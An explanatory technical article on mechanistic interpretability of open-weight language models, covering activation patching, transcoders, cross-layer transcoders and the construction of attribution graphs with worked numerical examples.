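# Circuit tracing and activation steering in open-weight language models

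## How a language model computes, and what open weights let a researcher do

Circuit tracing and activation steering are two methods for studying how a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works internally. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the internal steps that led to one of the model's outputs. In activation steering, a researcher changes the model's internal state while it runs to see how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it and not only by its inputs and outputs. Developers do not write these computations by hand. They design a training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

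Circuit tracing and activation steering both require access to the model's weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Outside researchers use the Google Gemma, Meta Llama and Alibaba Qwen families most for this work. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service.

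### One prompt through a transformer

A competent language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the prompt in a fixed series of steps. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. ("Colosseum" may take up several tokens, but we treat it as one here.) It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers learned in training.

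The usual way of describing the next steps comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The embeddings start off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. It carries a total, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

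$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the two blocks of layer $k$, attention and MLP, added to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can take the final vector apart and ask how much each component put in. One complication is that the model rescales the vector before each block reads it, by an amount that depends on the vector itself. Analysts usually treat that factor as a constant for the prompt in hand.

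At the start, the vector at the last position encodes the word "in" and nothing about landmarks. Information about the Colosseum has to reach that position before the model can predict "Rome", and attention heads do the moving. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head's computation splits into two parts:

- The QK part (for "query" and "key") settles where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, scores each pair by their dot product, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
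- The OV part (for "output" and "value") settles what the head copies. A fixed matrix transforms the vector at the source position, and the head adds the result to the stream at the current position, scaled by the attention weight.

A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ at position $i$. The QK part produces the weights $A_{ij}$, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ are the OV part. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and copy the information about location from that vector.

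The split between a head's QK and OV parts can cause errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK matrix links "in" and "at" to "keep", the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither has access to all three words at once. The split also lets a researcher run the model once, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed in a second run, which leaves only the OV parts to explain. Circuit tracing relies on this method. As a result, the graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* account for the information that flows between positions, but not for why a head attended where it did.

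After attention comes the MLP block, which works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ expands the vector into a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms each neuron's value (the simplest version sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ projects the result back into the stream. Each MLP neuron therefore responds to a particular pattern in the stream and writes a particular vector when it is active. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated variant, in which each neuron's value is the product of two values computed from the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes information between positions, while MLPs transform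 it and often supply stored facts. On that account, the step from "Colosseum" to "Rome" would likely happen in an MLP block.

After the last layer adds its output to the vector at the last position, a final matrix converts that vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" has the highest score.

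Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called this a major weakness and said they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers. Much of the later work on circuits tries to address this problem, especially by using transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer with units that are easier to interpret.

### Neurons, superposition and directions

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a natural set of axes. The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating it together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Early research on image networks studied individual neurons, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience.

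Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attempts to label neurons in bulk also did poorly. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites that figure among several results that support the same conclusion. Attention heads are polysemantic too.

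The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. This error does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, or if the next step discards negative values. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more directions at nearly right angles than it has dimensions, and the errors can be much smaller. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions, so its activity appears to mix many concepts.

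*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out the idea of superposition in small artificial networks. It predicts that neurons will be highly polysemantic where concepts are rare, which fits the extremely polysemantic neurons in the first MLP layers of language models. The paper suggests that superposition itself probably carries over to real networks, but that the detailed geometry is much less likely to. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arises even though the network has enough neurons for every concept. Barez and colleagues also mention recent work that finds MLP neurons easier to interpret than commonly thought.

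If concepts do not line up with neurons, they may line up with directions in activation space, the space whose points are all the possible values of an activation vector. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

with $\alpha_i$ giving the strength of concept $i$ on the present input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "furriness" as its example. If the activation vector extends far along the furriness direction, the model is representing the input as involving a lot of fur. To measure a concept, one projects the vector onto its direction. To turn the concept up, one adds more of the direction, and a steering vector does just that.

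Linear directions work fairly well in practice, but there are well-documented exceptions, including concepts that take up several dimensions. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the same model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has located.

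### Correlation, intervention and attribution

Evidence for claims about a model's internals varies in strength, and the weakest kind is a correlation found in activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose a researcher records the activations at one layer over many prompts and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the model will refuse. A good score shows that the researcher can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that causes both the activations and the refusal.

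In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation and records the effect. The crudest kind is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special role in the model. A drawback of ablation is clear with the Colosseum prompt, where the activations carry several facts at once (the sentence is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, the statement is about a location), and ablating a component does damage if any one of them matters.

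Activation patching is more selective. It overwrites an activation with the value from a different prompt:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at the position of the landmark, with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

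A shift towards "Paris" means that the activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The other prompt determines what the experiment tests. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the components that track the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate those that select which attribute to recall.

A component can matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, overlooks this when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. If a later component needs two inputs together, patching in only one will not produce "Paris", although both matter. If either input is enough, disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish between two experiments. Copying activations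 from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary. Real models do contain redundancy. When researchers ablate an attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over most of its function, which makes the original head look far less important than it is. One study put this compensation at about 70 per cent.

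Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all components with two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of an output score $M$ (for example, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome"), which is how fast $M$ changes as each activation changes. If a patch would move an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, its true effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and the estimate is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, the gradient times the change in activation.

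The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the slope stays constant along the way. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimated with true effects on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, or almost none. A different rule for the backward pass raised it to 0.956. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the nonlinear parts of the network downstream of the patched component rather than to the component itself. They propose screening every component with gradients, flagging the doubtful estimates, and recomputing those with a correction. This correction cut the error by up to 82 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

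Circuit tracing is also an attribution method, but it computes its slopes on a substitute for the model, in which attention patterns are fixed and transcoders replace the MLPs. The direct effects between units are linear there, so the arithmetic is exact for the substitute, though not necessarily for the original model.

### What downloadable weights permit

Circuit tracing and activation steering require access to the values a model computes between input and output. A commercial service typically returns text but not activations or gradients. Researchers who run a model on their own machine can record activations, compute gradients, overwrite values mid-run, change the weights, and train additional networks on what they record. An edit can take little code. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons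 in one MLP layer to 10 at the last position. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth".

Researchers who can download a model may still lack the hardware to use it. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sampled 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, which scored under 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In response, they built a shared service that hosts large open-weight models and runs other people's experiments on them.

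A model with open weights may come without its training data or code. Google, Meta and Alibaba, for example, have not published the full training text of Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Circuit tracing and steering need only the final weights, so a researcher can find a direction for refusal in such a model and test it, but cannot look up which documents gave rise to it or repeat the training without them. A few model families allow that kind of work, among them EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which come with their data, their code and saved copies of the weights from various points in training.

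Both methods are recent. Steering vectors for language models drew wide notice in 2023. The post "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" appeared on 13 May of that year, according to *Activation Engineering*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to find circuits. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended essentially the same logic into attribution graphs, which they published on 27 March 2025. They worked on a small in-house model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both closed. On 29 May, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced a free library that builds such graphs for open-weight models, with examples on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

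## Transcoders: replacing the model's hidden layers with readable features

Circuit tracing needs units that are easier to interpret than neurons and a simple way to calculate how one unit affects another. Transcoders provide both, and are a variant of the earlier sparse autoencoder, which provides only the units.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks down the activation vector at one point in a model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

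$$f = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder gives every feature a strength, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by its strength and adds the results to rebuild $h$. An SAE has many more features than $h$ has entries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to a million features on Google's Gemma 3 models.

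Training pushes the SAE to rebuild $h$ accurately while keeping few features active. If activations are sums of a few concept directions, learning one feature per concept should be a good way to do both. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

SAEs work less well for circuits. One SAE can describe an MLP's input vector and another its output vector, but neither describes how the MLP computes the output from the input. A typical SAE feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If $z$ is the strength of a feature before the MLP and $z'$ the strength of one after, the usual estimate of the first feature's effect on the second is $z \cdot \partial z'/\partial z$. The slope $\partial z'/\partial z$ depends on the state of all those neurons, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

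Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate the problem. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. It would not show whether English surnames also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish feature is active on some prompts where the later one is not.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. The version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained minimises

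$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, $z$ is the list of its feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets against accuracy. Because the transcoder takes the place of the MLP, a path from one feature to a later one no longer runs through any neurons. When feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ are at the same token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

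$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends. If a feature for Roman landmarks has strength 4 and its dot product with a "say Rome" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input on this prompt, and it would add 1 on a prompt where its strength was 2. For a path that runs through an attention head, the head's OV matrix and its attention weight enter the product as well.

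The fixed part can be informative by itself. Using only the weights of the model and the transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames. The weights alone are less informative about connections between features. Ameisen and colleagues found many large dot products between features that are never active together, and such connections have no effect on what the model does. They had to use statistics on which features are active together to filter out these connections.

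A transcoder would be little use if its features were harder to interpret than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by mixing 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features, all from one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judging each without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample was small and the researchers did the judging themselves, but the result gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

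McDougall and colleagues trained skip transcoders, which add a direct linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The map captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features can represent the rest. This reduced the error for a given number of active features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

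The encoder at layer $\ell$ computes the feature strengths $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature. Under superposition, concept directions overlap slightly, so an absent concept can still give a weak reading. The threshold can remove these weak readings without reducing the strong ones.

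The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. If a model computes something early and several later layers repeat or strengthen it, the CLT can represent this with one feature, whereas per-layer transcoders would need a similar feature in each layer.

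Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared error, added up over layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$$

The CLT is compared with the model at every layer, not just at the final output. A network that only had to match the final output could produce it through quite different steps. Matching each layer makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

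The sparsity penalty is

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Without the sparsity penalty, the CLT could use all its features on every token, and no single feature would need to stand for anything. Because $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The older penalty $\|z\|_1$ grows in proportion to strength, so training with it tends to understate strong features. The new penalty also includes the factor $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$, the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If it depended on $a_i^\ell$ alone, training could lower it without changing the output by halving a feature's strength and doubling its decoder vectors. The constant $c$ controls how soon the penalty levels off, and $\lambda$ has the same role as before. Ameisen and colleagues chose their settings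 partly by eye, aiming for a number of active features (in the low hundreds at most) that gave readable results.

### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's estimate and the attention layers left unchanged. Running it is a harder test of the CLT than measuring the error layer by layer. The CLT is trained only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model its errors change the inputs to later layers and can build up.

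Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of various sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figures for the largest are:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Reconstruction error | Features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

On the 18-layer model, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. The CLT for Haiku had three times as many features in total and had more of them active per token, yet its error was nearly twice as large.

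The replacement model for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with the books removed. To exclude trivial cases, they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80 per cent confidence. The match rate on ordinary text could be higher, because this selection removed many easy tokens, or lower, because it also removed tokens the original got wrong, where its first choice may be only slightly ahead of its second. A match rate of 50 per cent is far above chance, since there are many thousands of tokens to choose from, but the replacement model still missed the correct token on half of these prompts.

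For this reason Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. This model adds the CLT's error back in as a constant at every layer and position, and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's, but because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the features play the same part in the original model.

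### Shorter paths, different causes

CLTs make circuits shorter. Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy prompt about capital cities with both kinds of transcoder. The average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

One important reason is that per-layer transcoders can represent the same concept again in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven consecutive features for Copenhagen. The CLT's only Copenhagen features read at layer 1 and wrote directly to the later layers. Such chains probably form because the residual stream vector in many models gets longer from layer to layer, so early information makes up a smaller share of it unless later layers write it again. McDougall and colleagues found similar repetition in Gemma 3. When they combined single-layer dictionaries to initialise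 their multi-layer ones, they got sets of near-duplicates from different layers and had to devise a procedure to avoid them.

Long chains are tedious to read and fragile. If one of the seven layers has no good Copenhagen feature, the chain breaks there. The CLT avoids that risk, but its causal structure is no longer the model's. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If the original model does work this way, the CLT's graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it may have the right answer and the right concepts. This is a reason to prefer per-layer transcoders for finding the layer at which a model reaches an answer.

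### Public transcoders and what they cost

Outside researchers rarely have to train their own transcoders for small open-weight models. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer, the open library for building attribution graphs. They based its first Gemma graphs on transcoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 suite for Gemma 2. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December. It provides SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest models.

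In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues had made for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. BluelightAI has also released CLTs for Qwen 3. Qwen-Scope, Alibaba Cloud's toolkit for Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, consists of SAEs, which don't let researchers trace features through the MLPs as directly as transcoders do. Most of the other sets below come from the list of supported models in circuit-tracer's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

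| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M and 1B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | From BluelightAI |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | None listed | Yes |

None of these sets is for a model with more than 27 billion parameters. Much of the work also relies on a few older sets. In September 2026, *Circuit-Diff*, a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, used the 426,000-feature CLT that Piotrowski and Hanna published for Gemma 2 2B in 2025.

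In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* an update that lets circuit-tracer also load transcoders from Meta. The same post describes the OpenMOSS group's replacement model for Qwen 3 1.7B, which goes further than the others by including sparse, readable features for the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

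CLTs are scarcer than per-layer transcoders because they are larger. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, because the features at each layer need a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) use Llama 3.2 1B as the main example in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs. The model has 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and they used 65,536 features per layer. A CLT of that size has about 20 billion parameters, though it imitates only parts of a 1-billion-parameter model. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have about 4 billion.

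Draye and colleagues trained this CLT on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 136 H100-hours. The stored activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to about 4. Across their Llama and GPT-2 runs, the CLTs accounted for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. A university group could manage training on this scale, but the compute needed rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version, which would also need three times as much training text.

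Per-layer transcoders can also take a lot of compute to train if the training set is large. Researchers at Meta used 10 billion tokens and 32 Nvidia H200 processors for *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues argue that CLTs are worth the compute because they need fewer features to reach a given quality and performed as well as per-layer transcoders or better with the same training compute. They add that per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, which need no extra training, can also give useful graphs.

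### Feature splitting and absorption

More features and more training reduce the reconstruction error, but they do not ensure that the features match the concepts a researcher has in mind. Two problems in particular affect both SAEs and transcoders.

In feature splitting, several narrow features take the place of a broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specialised as the CLT grew. Each narrow feature may be readable, standing for a different context that calls for the word. But two prompts that seem to trigger the same mechanism can then produce graphs with different features, which makes it hard to tell whether a circuit generalises. The researchers got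 around this by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". The feature was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

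The sparsity penalty causes this. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, so an SAE with one feature for each concept has to activate two features. If the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature's output, it can leave the general feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE learned one feature for the general concept alone and another for both combined.

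They also confirmed that in Gemma the "short" feature represents the word's first letter in place of the "starts with S" feature. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including their own for small Qwen and Llama models. Changing the number of features or the strength of the penalty did not eliminate it. Their experiments were on SAEs, but the argument applies to any dictionary that is penalised for each active feature, and Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of their CLTs. In a graph of how a model spells "short", the "starts with S" feature could be missing even though the model uses that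 information. A researcher who assumed that a missing feature meant unused information would conclude that the model had memorised the word's first letter as a special case.

Several groups are trying to build dictionaries in which broad and narrow features can coexist. One method, Matryoshka training, orders the features and requires the first few to give a decent reconstruction on their own, so that general concepts keep their own features. McDougall and colleagues used it for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, but they still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question. The more recent *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in an explicit hierarchy and tests for both problems with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task.

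## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer back to the prompt

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at a single next token. For "The Colosseum is in", the graph would contain the features that were active on those words and show how much each one added to later features and to the score of "Rome". Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model with a linear substitute specific to the prompt. They use it to compute the graph, cut the graph down to its most influential parts, and group and label what remains. They then test the explanation on the original model.

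### Making the model linear for one prompt

To build the local replacement model, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt and saves the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream before each block, and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. The local replacement model reuses these values, so it matches the original on this prompt but not on others. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

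Freezing these values leaves only one kind of nonlinearity, the features' activation function. The path from one feature's output to the next feature's input contains only additions and multiplications by constants.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes.
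- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt.
- An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.
- A logit node stands for a likely next token. Hanna and Ameisen include enough of these to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

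Inactive features have no nodes. If the model gave an answer because something suppressed a feature, the graph will not show the suppression unless the researcher suspects it and adds the feature by hand.

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ gives the source's direct contribution to the target's input:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature. The virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation, summed over all the linear paths between the two features. Some paths stay at one position in the residual stream, and others go through one or more attention heads.

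Suppose a feature for Roman landmarks has strength 4 at "Colosseum", and a "say Rome" feature reads from the stream at the last position. One head gives "Colosseum" an attention weight of 0.5. The head's OV matrix transforms the landmark feature's direction, and the dot product of the result with the direction that the "say Rome" feature reads is 0.6. If we leave out the rescaling factor, this path adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the "say Rome" feature's input.

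For a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the virtual weight has a term for each layer that the feature writes to between source and target:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J_\ell$ combines all the paths from the source's position at that layer to the target. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

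There are far too many paths to list one by one, but a backward pass adds them all up:

1. Choose a target node and take the vector that it reads. For a feature this is its encoder direction. For a logit it is the token's vector in the model's final matrix, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary. (Subtracting the average removes effects that raise every token's score equally, which would not change the probabilities.)
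2. Insert this vector as a gradient at the target's input and run the backward pass, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the rescaling factors.
3. At each earlier point, take the dot product of the arriving gradient and the vector that the source wrote there. That vector is the token's embedding, the error, or the feature's activation times its decoder vector.
4. Repeat for the next target.

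Each pass gives all the edges into one target. The edge weights are exact for that prompt, unlike the estimates from attribution patching, because the gradient between features is constant in the local replacement model. The weights of the edges into a feature, plus its constant bias if it has one, add up to the feature's input before the activation function.

### Influence in a toy graph

Most features affect the output through other features, so a single edge says little about how much a node matters. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with an influence score, which adds up all the paths from a node to the logit. A graph with one token, two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one logit is enough to show the calculation:

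| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token to F1 | 3 | 1 |
| F1 to F2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Error to F2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| F2 to logit | 6 | 0.75 |
| F1 to logit | 2 | 0.25 |

F1 receives 3 from the token and has a bias of −1, so its activation is 2. Its virtual weight to F2 is also 2, which makes the edge 2 × 2 = 4. To get the last column, we divide each edge by the total going into its target. F2 receives 5 in all, and four fifths of that comes from F1.

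Working back from the logit:

- F2 supplies 0.75 of the logit's input, so its influence is 0.75.
- F1 supplies 0.25 directly and another 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through F2. Its influence is 0.85.
- The error node acts only through F2, so its influence is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
- The token acts only through F1 and supplies all of F1's input, so its influence is also 0.85.

For a real graph, a computer does the same calculation with matrices. With the nodes in the order token, error, F1, F2, logit, and with targets as rows and sources as columns, the shares are

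$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&0.2&0.8&0&0\\0&0&0.25&0.75&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ those with two, and so on. The bottom row of $A^2$ is (0.25, 0.15, 0.6, 0, 0), and that of $A^3$ is (0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0). There are no longer paths. Adding these to the bottom row of $A$ gives (0.85, 0.15, 0.85, 0.75, 0), the same influences as before. The sum over paths of every length has a short form:

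$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If there are several logit nodes, a node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows of $B$, weighted by each token's probability.

Real graphs also have negative edges, and the method takes their absolute values before it computes the shares. A feature that lowers the score of "Rome" therefore counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount, and two paths that cancel each other both count in full. To tell whether a feature helped or hindered the answer, a researcher has to check the signs of the original edges.

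### How much of the answer the graph explains

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from tokens rather than error nodes. In the toy graph, it is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15) = 0.85.

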